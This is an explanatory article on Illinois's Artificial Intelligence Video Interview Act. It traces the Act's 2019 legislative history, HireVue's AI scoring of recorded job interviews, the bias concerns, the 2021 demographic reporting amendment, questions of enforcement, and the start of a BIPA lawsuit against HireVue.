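# The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act

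## How Illinois came to regulate AI-scored video interviews in 2019

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act was the first US law on job interviews assessed by software. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on August 9, 2019, and it took effect on January 1, 2020. The Act applies to employers that ask applicants to film answers to interview questions and then use AI analysis on the videos, but it does not define "AI analysis". These employers must first tell applicants about the software, explain broadly how it works and get their consent.

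In a recorded video interview, the applicant films answers to set questions on a phone or computer, with no interviewer present, and submits the recording. Some employers have a recruiter watch it later. Washington Post reporter Harwell (2019), in *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job*, found that Goldman Sachs used video interviews without automated scoring. The Act concerns employers that added automated scoring.

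### How the software scored an applicant

HireVue, based in Utah, was the leading seller of these scores. It started with video-interview software and added automated assessment in 2014. By late 2019, according to Harwell, more than 100 employers, including Hilton and Unilever, used the assessment, which had analyzed more than a million job seekers. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues reviewed the websites of 18 vendors of algorithmic hiring tests in April 2019 and found six that analyzed video.

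HireVue's chief technology officer, Loren Larsen, told Harwell that an employer's current workers, both high and low achievers, took the assessment first. HireVue then matched their recordings with their results at work, such as whether they had met sales quotas or how fast they had resolved customer calls. A model trained this way learns whatever features of speech and manner correlate with good results in that workforce.

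The applicant then spent roughly 30 minutes answering about half a dozen questions chosen by the employer. The software extracted features from the applicant's words, the sound of the voice (tone, for instance) and the movements of the face. Nathan Mondragon, HireVue's chief industrial-organizational psychologist, told Harwell that one interview could yield up to 500,000 data points and that the face could make up 29 percent of the score. An undated HireVue help page, however, gives around 25,000 data points, and EPIC's *Consumer Cases*, a page by the privacy group that later filed a complaint against the company, cites a HireVue range of 10 to 30 percent for the face.

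The model used these features to estimate traits such as "willingness to learn" and "personal stability", and sorted applicants into high, medium and low tiers by their likelihood of success. Employers could still pick someone from the bottom tier, but they mostly didn't. Hilton's head of recruitment told Harwell that recruiters rarely needed to look beyond the applicants the system ranked highly. Applicants never saw their scores.

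HireVue also tested its models for bias before using them. HireVue's *Train, Validate, Re-train* describes looking for factors that contribute to adverse impact, removing them and training the model again. Raghavan and colleagues found that HireVue, like other vendors that made concrete claims about bias, relied on the "4/5 rule", a federal rule of thumb. Under that rule, a selection method looks suspect if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. If 50 percent of men get through, for example, at least 40 percent of women should too. The rule only compares selection rates, so a tool can pass it while being useless at predicting who will do the job well. Most vendors' websites did not make clear whether or how the vendor had validated its models' predictions.

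### The case for the tools, and the doubts

Employers liked the speed of automated interviews. Hilton's executives said the interviews had helped cut the average time to hire from six weeks to five days, Harwell reported, and Unilever said it saved 100,000 hours of interviewing and about $1 million a year. Vendors also argued that software was more consistent than people. Larsen called the human recruiter the "ultimate black box" and said people lose jobs over their shoes or an untucked shirt. Unilever said its "diversity hires" had risen by about 16 percent. An executive at Delta Air Lines, which used HireVue to hire flight attendants, made a similar claim about equal opportunity in TechTarget's *A backlash emerges over automated interviewing*, and said Delta's own team checked the software's recommendations for adverse impact.

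All of these numbers and assurances came from companies that sold or had bought the product. HireVue declined to open its system to an independent audit, though Larsen said the company was exploring one. Comparing the software with human recruiters is fair, since human interviewers do discriminate, but the comparison doesn't establish that the software discriminated less.

The sharpest scientific doubts concerned facial analysis. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a neuroscientist who studies emotion, had recently led a team that reviewed more than 1,000 papers on facial expression. The team concluded that software had become good at detecting movements, such as a frown, but remained poor at interpreting them, particularly across cultures. Barrett told Harwell that people scowl when they are concentrating or have gas. Raghavan and colleagues added that several commercial face-analysis products had shown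 different error rates by gender and race, and that vendors often bought this component from other firms and so could not examine it thoroughly.

The training data raised a separate concern, which would apply even if the software read faces perfectly. Raghavan and colleagues noted that a model trained on data about current employees tends to favor applicants who resemble people the employer has already hired. The employer has no record of how the people it turned away would have performed.

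Facial analysis caught the attention of an Illinois legislator in the spring of 2019, when it was still part of HireVue's product. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* dates its removal to March 2020, although the company did not announce the change until January 2021. The article reports HireVue's explanation that language analysis had improved so much that visual analysis no longer added significant value. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) attributes the decision partly to criticism.

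### From a DePaul classroom to the House floor

Jaime Andrade Jr., a Democrat from Chicago, chaired the Illinois House committee on cybersecurity, data analytics and IT. He was also partway through a master's degree at DePaul University, where he first heard of employers using facial expressions in hiring during a data analytics class. He talked to a professor, did some research and concluded, as he told TechTarget, that people "should have a right to know this is happening."

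He filed House Bill 2557 on February 13, 2019. As filed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act* (2019) was less than two pages long. It required employers to notify applicants in writing that AI might analyze their facial expressions, give them an information sheet on how the AI worked, and get their written consent. Employers could share videos only with people whose expertise they needed to evaluate the applicant, and had to erase every video within 30 days of finishing the hiring process. The House Labor and Commerce Committee approved the bill 25-0 on March 6.

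The full House debated the bill on March 27. The Illinois House of Representatives' *Transcription Debate* (2019) shows Andrade explaining the practice to colleagues, most of whom had not heard of it. When asked whether it was really happening, he said that a hotel had received 48,000 applications and automatically rejected 28,000 of them based on a three-minute video. He did not name the hotel and cited only "articles" as his source, so the figures remain his claim. He also said that the result had "nothing to do with the answers". If the hotel's vendor was HireVue, this was wrong according to the company, which said that words and voice made up most of the score.

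Several members wanted to be sure that the bill would place little burden on employers. Andrade told Rep. Batinick that notice could be verbal, and agreed with Rep. Wheeler that it could be written, verbal or electronic. But the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act*, which members were about to vote on, still required notice "in writing". That wording ruled out a phone call, though it might have allowed an email.

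Rep. Mary Flowers, a Chicago Democrat, objected instead that the bill did too little. Andrade had said that vendors built their models on an employer's "model employee", and Flowers asked who those employees were likely to be. If the group included no African Americans or Hispanics, she argued, everyone knew who would not get the job. She said that telling applicants about such a system would not fix it, and that employers could answer any complaint by saying they had followed the law. "You're giving them a way out," she told Andrade. She wanted guidelines on the technology itself during that session.

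Andrade replied that the bill did not legalize anything or permit racial discrimination. He said companies were already using AI in video interviews without telling anyone, and that he wanted to take "baby steps". Flowers called the bill a giant step in the wrong direction and said she would not contribute to "racist artificial intelligence".

Andrade had the stronger legal argument, because complying with a notice requirement does not excuse discrimination. Flowers also said that she would be unable to sue because the AI, not a biased person, had made the decision. But employers are responsible for their hiring decisions under federal civil rights law, as Raghavan and colleagues explain, and a claim of disparate impact (disproportionate harm to a protected group) does not require proof of intent. Her practical concern was still valid, because rejected applicants who never see their own scores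 or anyone else's have very little evidence to support a case, and House Bill 2557 did not require employers to test their tools for bias or publish anything.

Andrade's answer to that gap was another bill, which he told Flowers "was held for the bigger ethics package". He gave no number, but the description fits the Illinois General Assembly's *HB2991* (2019), which he had filed on February 14. It would have barred employers that used predictive analytics on applicants from considering data about an applicant's preferences that correlated with race or zip code. Employers hiring more than 50 Illinois residents a year would also have had to devise procedures to avoid inadvertently considering any information that correlated with either. The ban on preference data was plainly aimed at things like where a person shops and probably would not have covered facial expressions, though the duty to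 devise procedures might have.

HB 2991 never got a floor vote. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 2991* (2019), the committee sent it to a subcommittee on March 6, the day it approved the video bill, and it went back to the Rules Committee two days after the House debate. It died when the session ended in January 2021. So did a second Andrade bill with the same synopsis, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3415* (2019). Andrade kept refiling the idea, and his 2023 version, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3773* (2023), became the 2024 Human Rights Act amendment.

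Rep. Williams raised a different problem, asking whether the bill restricted what companies could do with the 500,000 data points. Andrade first answered that it only required notice, then pointed in his closing remarks to the limit on sharing. That limit covered the videos, with no mention of the data that software extracts from them.

The House passed the bill with 101 in favor, 3 against and 4 voting present. Flowers was among the opponents.

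### What the Senate changed

The House vote drew businesses' attention to the bill. Tyler Diers, a lobbyist for the Illinois Chamber of Commerce, told TechTarget that the Chamber's clients then got in touch to ask for changes. On May 16 the Senate sponsor, Iris Martinez, filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 2557* (2019), which changed nearly every clause.

| Subject | Text the House passed in March | Text after the Senate amendment |
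|---|---|---|
| Notice | In writing | Any form |
| What the notice covers | AI analysis of "facial expressions" | AI analysis of the "video interview" |
| Explanation | An information sheet on what characteristics the AI uses | Information on what "general types of" characteristics it uses |
| Consent | Written | Any form |
| Sharing of videos | Only with people whose expertise is necessary | Only with people whose "expertise or technology" is necessary |
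| Deletion | Automatic, within 30 days of the end of hiring | Only if the applicant asks, within 30 days of the request |

Most of these changes eased the requirements on employers. Dropping "in writing" matched the text to what Andrade had already told the House, but it made it harder for an applicant to prove later that no notice came. The change from "facial expressions" to "video interview" required more of employers, because it extended the notice to the analysis of words and voice. Under the House wording, the required notice would have made little sense for HireVue's product once the company stopped scoring faces, less than three months after the Act took effect.

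Diers defended the change to the deletion rule by arguing that erasing videos after 30 days would stop employers from using them "to make the software better". Diers added that some candidates might want their interview kept on file for another application. Vendors do need old recordings to check or retrain a model, but that use serves employers and vendors, not applicants. Diers did not mention that keeping records could also help applicants by making audits possible. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a Cornell scholar of labor relations and law, had argued for compulsory data retention so that outsiders could audit hiring systems for discrimination. The amended bill let employers decide whether to keep videos, let applicants have them deleted, and did not provide for audits.

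The Illinois Chamber of Commerce says in its *2019 Spring End of Session Report* (2019) that it worked with the sponsor of House Bill 2557 and ended up supporting the bill. But that spring it opposed a bill on microphone-enabled devices because of what it called a "back-door private right of action", meaning a way for individuals to sue. It also promoted a bill to remove that right from BIPA, the state's 2008 biometric privacy law. House Bill 2557 gave applicants no express right to sue, either before or after the amendment.

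### The final votes and HireVue's reaction

On May 23, according to the Illinois Senate's *Senate Transcript* (2019), Martinez described the bill to the Senate in one sentence and offered to take questions. Nobody asked any, and the bill passed 58-0. The House accepted the Senate's changes on May 29 by a vote of 115-0.

The next day Bloomberg Law's *‘Hiring Robots’ Restrictions Passed by Illinois Legislature* (2019) reported "unanimous support" for the measure. That is accurate for the two May votes but leaves out the first House vote, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 2557* (2019) records as 101-3, with 4 voting present. The May tally doesn't establish that the opponents changed their minds, because the Illinois House has 118 seats and as many as three members may not have voted.

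HireVue welcomed the result. On August 1, its chief executive told customers in *The Artificial Intelligence Video Interviewing Act* (Parker, 2019) to expect "very little, if any, change", because HireVue already required candidates' consent and had spent years preparing customers for the European Union's data protection law. Parker also wrote that HireVue and its customers had always informed candidates about the assessments, whereas Andrade had told the House that companies in the industry assessed candidates "without even notifying you". Neither offered evidence, and they could both be right if HireVue's practice was better than its competitors'. If Parker was right about HireVue, the Act required the market leader to do roughly what it was already doing.

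Parker wanted disclosure rules to cover every use of AI in recruiting, and called scored video interviews "a subset of a subset" of those uses. Pritzker signed the bill eight days later.

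## What employers have had to do since January 2020

The Act's original requirements are in three sections. Section 5 covers what an employer must do before the interview, Section 10 limits who may see the video, and Section 15 lets the applicant have it deleted. The source note under *Disclosure of the use of artificial intelligence analysis*, the Illinois General Assembly's compiled text of Section 5, lists only the 2019 act, so the section's wording is the same in 2026 as it was in 2020.

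### Notice, explanation and consent

Section 5 applies to an employer that "asks applicants to record video interviews", uses AI analysis on the "applicant-submitted videos" and is filling a position "based in Illinois". An employer whose recruiters watch the recordings without AI analysis has no duties under this section. Most of HireVue's customers were in this position in January 2021. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, told Fortune that only about 20 percent of them used its predictive scoring.

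An employer that uses AI to analyze video interviews must notify each applicant that AI may be used to analyze the interview and assess their fitness for the job. It must also explain how the AI works and what "general types of characteristics" it uses to evaluate people, and get the applicant's consent to be evaluated "as described in the information provided". Because of the Senate amendment, none of this has to be in writing.

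Kammerer (2022), in *Hired by a Robot*, interprets the words "as described" to mean that applicants consent only to the uses of AI the employer has described to them. On this reading, if an employer tells applicants that the AI evaluates attitude and honesty but uses it to evaluate language competency, they have not consented to the language evaluation. By the same logic, an employer whose vendor adds a new type of analysis halfway through a hiring round would need to explain it and ask for consent again, although the Act does not mention updates.

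The Act sets no minimum time between the request for consent and the interview, and Kammerer points out that an employer could ask for consent only minutes beforehand. The opening words of Section 5 are a little stricter, requiring the employer to finish all three steps "before asking applicants to submit video interviews". Read literally, this rules out an email that invites someone to record and puts the consent box behind the link. A cautious employer would send the notice first and the link after the applicant agrees, but it could still do both on the same morning.

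### Sharing and deletion

Under Section 10, an employer may share applicants' videos only with people whose "expertise or technology is necessary" to evaluate an applicant's fitness for a position. An employer may therefore have a vendor host and score the interviews, but may not sell the videos to a data broker.

The law firm Alston & Bird, commenting on the bill in 2019, thought Section 10 might also keep Illinois applicants' videos out of vendors' training data, since a vendor can evaluate an applicant without training on the video. That reading is contestable, because the clause restricts who receives a video but does not address what a legitimate recipient does with it. The negotiations over the bill are also evidence against it, since the Illinois Chamber of Commerce had opposed automatic deletion partly so that employers could use old interviews to improve the software.

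Under Section 15, applicants can ask an employer to delete their interview at any time, without giving a reason. Within 30 days of receiving the request, the employer must delete the interview and instruct everyone else who received a copy to do the same, "including all electronically generated backup copies". Alston & Bird doubted that employers and vendors could always do this, because some cloud providers may not allow complete deletion of backups.

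Nearly all of these duties fall on the employer. The vendor that built the software does not have to notify anyone, explain anything or obtain consent. It only has to delete its copies of a video when the employer tells it to, as does anyone else who has a copy. Applicants who want a video deleted therefore have to go through the employer, and Kammerer notes that HireVue told candidates to do this in its FAQ.

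### One application, from invitation to deletion

A Chicago insurer hiring a claims adjuster in spring 2021 might pay an outside vendor to host and score the interviews.

- March 1: The insurer emails an applicant that AI may analyze her video interview and consider her fitness for the job. The email explains that the software turns her answers into text, analyzes the text and her tone of voice, and predicts how well she would do the work.
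- March 3: She replies that she agrees.
- March 4: The insurer sends her the link for recording her answers.
- March 8: She records and submits them. The vendor stores and scores the video, which Section 10 permits because the insurer needs the vendor's technology to evaluate her.
- March 22: The insurer rejects her. The Act does not entitle her to the score or to a reason.
- April 6: She emails the insurer and asks it to delete her interview.
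- May 6: This is the insurer's last day to delete its copies and instruct the vendor to delete its own. The vendor must comply, backups included, but the Act gives it no separate deadline.

When an applicant asks for her interview to be deleted, the employer and its vendor can probably keep her score. Section 15 mentions "interviews" and "videos" but not scores or the data that software extracts from a recording. It is less clear whether they can keep a transcript, since a word-for-word record could arguably count as the interview, but the deletion instruction that the employer must pass on to the vendor covers only videos.

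### HireVue drops facial analysis

The Senate's change from "facial expressions" to "video interview" soon mattered, because HireVue dropped facial analysis in the Act's first months, removing it from "all of its new assessments", according to a company press release.

Zuloaga (2021), HireVue's chief data scientist, wrote in *Industry leadership* that for most jobs, visual analysis correlated far less with job performance than other parts of the assessment did. She told *Fortune* that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25 percent of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4 percent for roles with a lot of customer contact.

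Those numbers, which also came from HireVue, measure something different from the 29 percent of the score that the company's chief psychologist had attributed to the face in 2019. Zuloaga told SHRM that what people say and what their face does usually "align closely". If so, a model could base a large share of its score on the face and still lose very little accuracy without it, because the words carry much of the same information.

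Parker gave a less technical reason. He said in Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) that facial analysis had added some value for customers, "but it wasn't worth the concern". EPIC (2021) noted that the January 2021 announcement came a year after its complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. But the removal came about four months after EPIC filed the complaint in November 2019. The timing alone would prove little, but Parker's comment supports Fortune's account that criticism played a part.

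After the change, HireVue's software still transcribed the answers and analyzed the text, with pauses and tone of voice as small factors. Under the House wording, employers using it would still have had to give applicants an explanation and ask for their consent, but they could have argued that no notice was required. Under the enacted wording, their existing notice remained accurate, and they only had to update the explanation.

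### Where the wording is unclear

The Act does not define "artificial intelligence", "artificial intelligence analysis" or "employer", so much depends on the ordinary meaning of a few words.

A live video call that nobody records is outside the Act, even if software analyzes it as it happens. Recorded live calls are harder to classify, but the better reading is that they also fall outside, because a person on a live call doesn't submit a video, and the words "applicant-submitted" would otherwise add nothing. Andrade's description to the Illinois House of Representatives fits this reading. He described an employer emailing three questions and asking the applicant to send back the answers. Two other sources leave room for a broader reading. *Companies Using Video Interviewing Beware* (Forman, Glasser and Aibel, 2019) counts live interviews that a manager records for later viewers as one form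 of video interviewing, and does not suggest that the bill excluded them. The Senate sponsor's one-sentence summary, in the Illinois Senate transcript, refers broadly to AI analysis "during the interview process".

*Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment* (Mujtaba and Mahapatra, 2024) lists conducting video and phone interviews among the current uses of AI in hiring. Some newer AI interviewers, in use in 2025 and 2026, hold a conversation, asking a question aloud and choosing the next one based on the answer. The Act does not require fixed questions, so if the applicant films the session and submits it at the end, Section 5 applies as it would to an older tool. The text does not settle whether Section 5 applies if the platform captures the video itself during the conversation. An employer could argue that this is a live call with a machine on the other end. The applicant could reply that she recorded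 herself at the employer's request and that no human interviewer was present, which is the situation Andrade set out to regulate.

The Act clearly does not cover AI interviews conducted by phone or any other voice-only interviews, because they involve no video. This is odd, since the software might analyze the same words and tone that it would take from a video.

It is less clear whether the Act covers software that only transcribes. Alston & Bird thought that scoring an applicant's tone, face and word choice would count as AI, that automatic transcription "maybe" would, and that editing a video down to its key moments "possibly" would. Parker told Wired that HireVue had helped screen more than 6 million videos in 2020, and that in some cases it had simply transcribed the answers for a human interviewer. The required notice concerns AI that may "consider the applicant's fitness". Transcribing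 answers for a person to read doesn't do that, so the Act probably doesn't cover transcription alone. If another program then scores the transcript, it is safer for the employer to assume that Section 5 applies, because otherwise any vendor could avoid the Act by putting transcription and scoring in separate programs.

Section 5 applies to positions based in Illinois, regardless of where the applicant lives. It covers someone in Indiana who applies for a job at a Chicago office, but not someone in Chicago who applies for a job at a Dallas office. The Act does not define "based", so it is unclear whether Section 5 covers a fully remote job with an Ohio company done from an apartment in Chicago. Sections 10 and 15 do not repeat the limit to Illinois positions or mention AI, so a literal reader could apply them to any applicant's video, but the Act's title and the legislative debates make that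 reading implausible.

The biggest gap in the Act concerns applicants who refuse AI evaluation. The Act explicitly bars employers from using AI to evaluate them, but Kammerer asks whether an employer may then drop them from the hiring pool or must screen them some other way. *Limits on AI Job Interviews*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said employers "must provide an alternative that doesn't involve AI", but the text from the Illinois General Assembly contains no such requirement. According to Parker, some HireVue clients chose to let candidates opt out of automated screening.

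Even if employers don't have to offer an alternative, the ban stops them from secretly scoring applicants who refuse AI analysis. One could argue that the legislature must have assumed an alternative, since a right to refuse does little for applicants if refusing ends the application. But an employer that rejects everyone who refuses, before any software analyzes a video, appears to comply with the Act. Other laws, particularly disability law, may still constrain it. Kammerer worries that applicants whose disabilities affect how they speak or move their eyes would then have to ask for an accommodation, and so reveal a disability that might have no bearing on the job.

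### Objections to consent, explanation and deletion

The refusal gap strengthens an objection from Ifeoma Ajunwa, the Cornell scholar who had called for compulsory data retention. She supported the Act's consent rule but told TechTarget that "the meaningfulness of such consent is diluted by the power imbalance" between applicant and employer. Someone who needs the job will agree to almost any screening method. Kammerer adds that a single checkbox with an optional explanation would work much like the "I understand" box on a website's terms of service. It might also raise the problem of a contract of adhesion, which one side drafts and the other cannot negotiate.

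Kammerer also partly defends the consent requirement, arguing that applicants who must decide before the interview are less likely to feel obligated than those already in the middle of it. Deciding early removes that pressure but leaves the main one, the risk of not getting the job. Consent would mean more if employers had to offer a human review to anyone who declined. As the Act stands, the consent step mostly ensures that applicants receive the notice. That has some value, since Andrade's original complaint was that applicants did not know about the software.

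Another objection is that an explanation can comply with the Act but give the applicant very little information. Forman and colleagues noted that the bill gave no guidance on what an employer must disclose to explain "how" the AI works. Alston & Bird doubted that employers could explain this in much detail, since they often don't know how the algorithm works and even the vendor may not fully know. The firm expected employers to describe what the AI does instead. A sentence such as "Our software analyzes your answers and communication style to predict job performance" might well be enough to comply, but it would not help an applicant prepare or spot a problem.

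The "as described" rule catches an employer that describes the wrong thing, as in Kammerer's example, but it also rewards vagueness, because a vague description covers more kinds of analysis than a precise one. A general explanation can still be useful if it names the right category. Zuloaga acknowledged to Wired that it may be hard to know whether something like a stutter affects the system's results. An applicant who stutters and learns that the software analyzes speech can ask for another format before recording anything, but the phrase "communication style" might not alert them. O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, which HireVue hired to examine one of its assessments, recommended telling candidates more about how the software would screen their answers, Fortune reported.

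Forman and colleagues warned that a deletion request could conflict with an employer's duty to preserve relevant material when it expects a lawsuit, and with other legal and regulatory obligations. Federal job discrimination rules, for instance, generally require employers to keep hiring records for at least a year. Section 15 has no exception for these duties. A federal duty would normally prevail over a state one, but the employer has to work that out itself within the 30-day deadline for deletion.

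*Algorithmic Bias and Accountability*, a Colorado law review article, argues that auditors can check hiring outcomes for fairness only if applicants disclose private information and agree to its retention. The conflict with Section 15's deletion requirement is narrower than this suggests, because the four-fifths rule only compares selection rates. To compare them, an auditor needs scores, outcomes and demographic data, which the Act does not require employers to delete.

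Other checks do need the recordings. HireVue's auditors suggested investigating whether the system treated candidates with different accents fairly, which scores alone can't show. They also found that minority candidates more often gave very short answers, which the software had trouble scoring and disproportionately flagged for human review. Someone would have to listen to those answers to find out whether the software had misheard them. A few deletions would hardly affect a large sample, but a rejected applicant who later suspects discrimination may find that her own deletion request destroyed the best evidence of what the software was scoring.

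## Reporting and enforcement from 2020 to 2026

The Act does not set a penalty or fixed damages for employers that break it, such as by skipping the notice or ignoring a request to delete a video. It also does not name an agency to handle complaints or expressly let applicants sue. Willner and Murphy (2022), in *Class Action Targeting Video Interview Technology Reminds Employers of Testing Risks*, told employers that the Act has no private right of action. They are probably right, but Illinois courts sometimes find a right to sue in a statute that doesn't mention one, and applicants would have a respectable argument for it here.

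### Could applicants sue anyway?

The Illinois Supreme Court's *Rice v. Marathon Petroleum Corporation* (2024) calls implying a right to sue an "extraordinary step", which courts should take only when a statute would be ineffective in practice without it. Courts consider four factors:

1. The plaintiff belongs to the group the statute was meant to benefit.
2. Her injury is of the kind the statute was designed to prevent.
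3. A private lawsuit fits the statute's purpose.
4. A private lawsuit is necessary to provide an adequate remedy.

The plaintiff in *Rice*, who was burned in a gasoline explosion, failed this test. She had relied on the state's law on leaking storage tanks, which was meant to protect the environment, and the lower court had pointed out that she could sue for negligence instead.

Job applicants would do better on the first two factors, since the Act exists to stop employers from scoring them without their knowledge or consent. They also have a good precedent on the fourth. In *Rodgers v. St. Mary's Hospital* (1992), the Illinois Supreme Court implied a right to sue under a law on the retention of X-rays, partly because the law had no specific administrative remedy. The court recounted that decision in *Metzger v. DaRosa* (2004), where it refused to imply a right for a state employee because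 the state's Personnel Code already provided a grievance process, a commission and criminal penalties. The Act has none of these, so it looks more like the X-ray law.

The main argument against letting applicants sue is that the legislature knows how to create a right to sue when it wants one. *Rice* makes this point, citing BIPA, the biometric privacy law. The Act passed eleven years after BIPA, while the Illinois Chamber of Commerce was lobbying against private lawsuits, so a court could reasonably conclude that the legislature left out a right to sue deliberately. An applicant would also have to prove how a missing notice had harmed her, which is hard if she doesn't know whether she would have got the job.

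Courts still occasionally imply such rights. In one case summarized by the Illinois State Bar Association, an employee refused to let her employer insure her life for its own benefit, and an appellate court revived her implied claim under the state Insurance Code. That claim also concerned consent at work, but it involved retaliation, a more tangible injury than a missing notice. Rep. Flowers's 2019 warning that applicants could not sue was too broad with respect to discrimination claims, but it may well be accurate for claims based on the Act's own duties.

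### The reporting duty

Andrade soon returned to bias, which the original Act did not address. On February 18, 2020, he introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4977* (2020), which would have required some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity (DCEO). It did not become law, and he filed the proposal again as House Bill 53 on January 13, 2021.

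The House passed the new bill 112-5, according to LegiScan's *IL HB0053* (2021). It took up the bill on the consent calendar, a list for bills that members expect to pass without debate. The Senate, which had passed the original Act 58-0, passed the new bill 43-11. Governor Pritzker signed it on July 9, 2021, and it took effect on January 1, 2022.

An amendment to the Act added Section 20, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Report of demographic data* sets out in full. An employer that "relies solely" on AI analysis of a video interview to decide who gets an in-person interview must report the race and ethnicity of applicants who got an in-person interview after the AI analysis, applicants who didn't, and applicants it hired. Each report covers the 12 months ending November 30 and is due by December 31. The Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity (DCEO) must then tell the governor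 and the legislature, by July 1, whether the data show "a racial bias in the use of artificial intelligence".

Andrade's first published draft of the 2020 bill already contained the narrow trigger, in almost the same words. In 2019, by contrast, the Senate loosened his earlier text after businesses asked for changes.

Section 20 does not specify how employers should learn an applicant's race, and some applicants will decline to answer if asked. It does not cover sex, age or disability, or require employers to report scores or the vendor's name. The data on hires are weak evidence about the software because they also reflect later interviews with people.

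### What DCEO would do with the numbers

Suppose an employer lets software choose whom to invite, and 400 white and 200 Black applicants submit videos. The software advances 200 of the white applicants and 70 of the Black applicants. The selection rates are 50 percent and 35 percent, and dividing the second by the first gives 0.70.

The ratio of 0.70 is below the 0.80 threshold in the federal four-fifths guideline. To pass, the tool would have had to advance 80 Black applicants, ten more than it did. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If both groups had the same underlying odds of advancing, a gap this wide would occur only about once in 2,000 hiring rounds. If each group had only 20 applicants, with 10 advancing from one and 7 from the other, the ratio would still be 0.70, but chance could easily explain it.

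DCEO would still have to decide whether a ratio of 0.70 amounts to "racial bias", which Section 20 does not define. The ratio shows a disparity but not its cause. Willner and Murphy explain that federal law lets an employer use a tool with a disproportionate impact if the tool reasonably measures job performance and no alternative that does less harm would work. Race and ethnicity data alone would not show DCEO whether a tool meets those conditions.

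It would also have to decide whether to analyze employers separately or together. Suppose two employers file reports, and each advances white and Black applicants at exactly the same rate:

| | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 320 of 400 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Employer B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |
| Both together | 340 of 500 (68%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |

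The combined ratio is about 0.51, a severe disparity that neither employer produced. It appears only because more of the Black applicants applied to the more selective employer. Combining the data can also hide a real disparity in the same way.

The four-fifths guideline, the obvious benchmark, is in doubt. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) uses in applying federal job discrimination law. In an opinion of June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretations of disparate impact law, including the Guidelines, rest on an unconstitutional reading of the statute. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its part of the Guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's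 *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

Section 20 does not mention the Guidelines, so rescinding them would not change what Illinois employers must report. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that employers would still be liable for disparate impact if the Guidelines were rescinded. DCEO could keep using the four-fifths ratio as simple arithmetic, but it would have less federal authority to cite if an employer objected.

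### How a recruiter's review can end the duty

The employer in the first example could have a recruiter look at each applicant's score for ten seconds before invitations go out. If she agrees with the software every time, the same 270 people advance and the ratio is still 0.70, but the employer can now argue that it doesn't rely "solely" on AI and has nothing to report.

A lawyer for the applicants could answer that a recruiter who never disagrees with the software isn't deciding anything. That is a sensible reading of "relies", but Section 20 sets no minimum amount of review, and an employer could easily have the recruiter overrule a few scores. The duty is harder to escape if the recruiter opens only the files of high scorers, as Hilton's recruiters mostly did, because the employer has then arguably let the software alone reject everyone else.

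Read literally, the section lets employers avoid the reporting requirement in other ways. An employer that combines the video score with a software-generated résumé score is not relying solely on a video interview, even though no person took part in the decision. An employer whose next round is a live video call is not choosing people for an "in-person interview". Employers can cite the text as a reason not to file, though a court might reject these readings as contrary to the section's purpose.

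Singling out employers with no human review makes some sense, since nobody there can catch the software's mistakes. But a biased score can also sway a recruiter, and Section 20 doesn't require data on how often that happens.

### Three years without data

The first report from the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity (DCEO) was a short letter in which its director, Kristin Richards (2023), told the governor and legislators that employers had reported no data for the year ending November 30, 2022. Richards (2024) reported the same for the year ending November 30, 2023, as did DCEO's *2024 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2025) for the year ending November 30, 2024.

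The next report, the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity's *2026 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report*, is dated June 2026. Under the statutory schedule, it should cover the year ending November 30, 2025. Its catalogue entry describes the reporting duty but gives no findings, so it does not show whether the run of years without data continued.

Without data, DCEO could not answer the question the legislature had asked. The three reports are therefore not evidence that AI interviews in Illinois were free of racial bias. The lack of data has at least three possible explanations.

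The first explanation is that no employer met the condition that triggers the reporting duty. This is plausible because a little human review might be enough to avoid the duty, and most of HireVue's customers did not use its AI scoring. Some employers may have added a human check because of Section 20, in which case the law would have changed their behavior without producing any data.

The second possible explanation is that some employers were required to report but did not. Section 20 has no penalty for failing to file, and filing could hurt an employer. An employer that reported the 0.70 ratio above would be giving the state evidence of a disparity, and Section 20 does not guarantee that this evidence would stay confidential.

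The third is that employers didn't know about the duty. Willner and Murphy's alert to employers came out on February 16, 2022, six weeks after the duty took effect. It lists the Act's rules on notice, explanation and consent but leaves out the reporting duty. A personnel manager could easily have missed a requirement that employment lawyers omitted when writing about the law.

In all three cases DCEO receives nothing. DCEO does not estimate in its reports how many employers the duty covers or describe any effort to find them. The narrow trigger seems the most likely main cause, but this is a guess based on the Act's wording and HireVue's account of its customers. Requiring every employer that uses AI analysis to file, even if only to state that a person reviews the scores, would be a better test. Comparing the filings with vendors' customer lists would then show which employers had failed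 to file.

### *Deyerler v. HireVue*

A lawsuit under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) put far more pressure on HireVue. BIPA covers biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face geometry. A company that collects them must tell people in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a policy on when it will destroy the data, and it may not profit from the data. Unlike the Act, BIPA lets anyone "aggrieved by a violation" sue, and it applies to vendors as well as employers.

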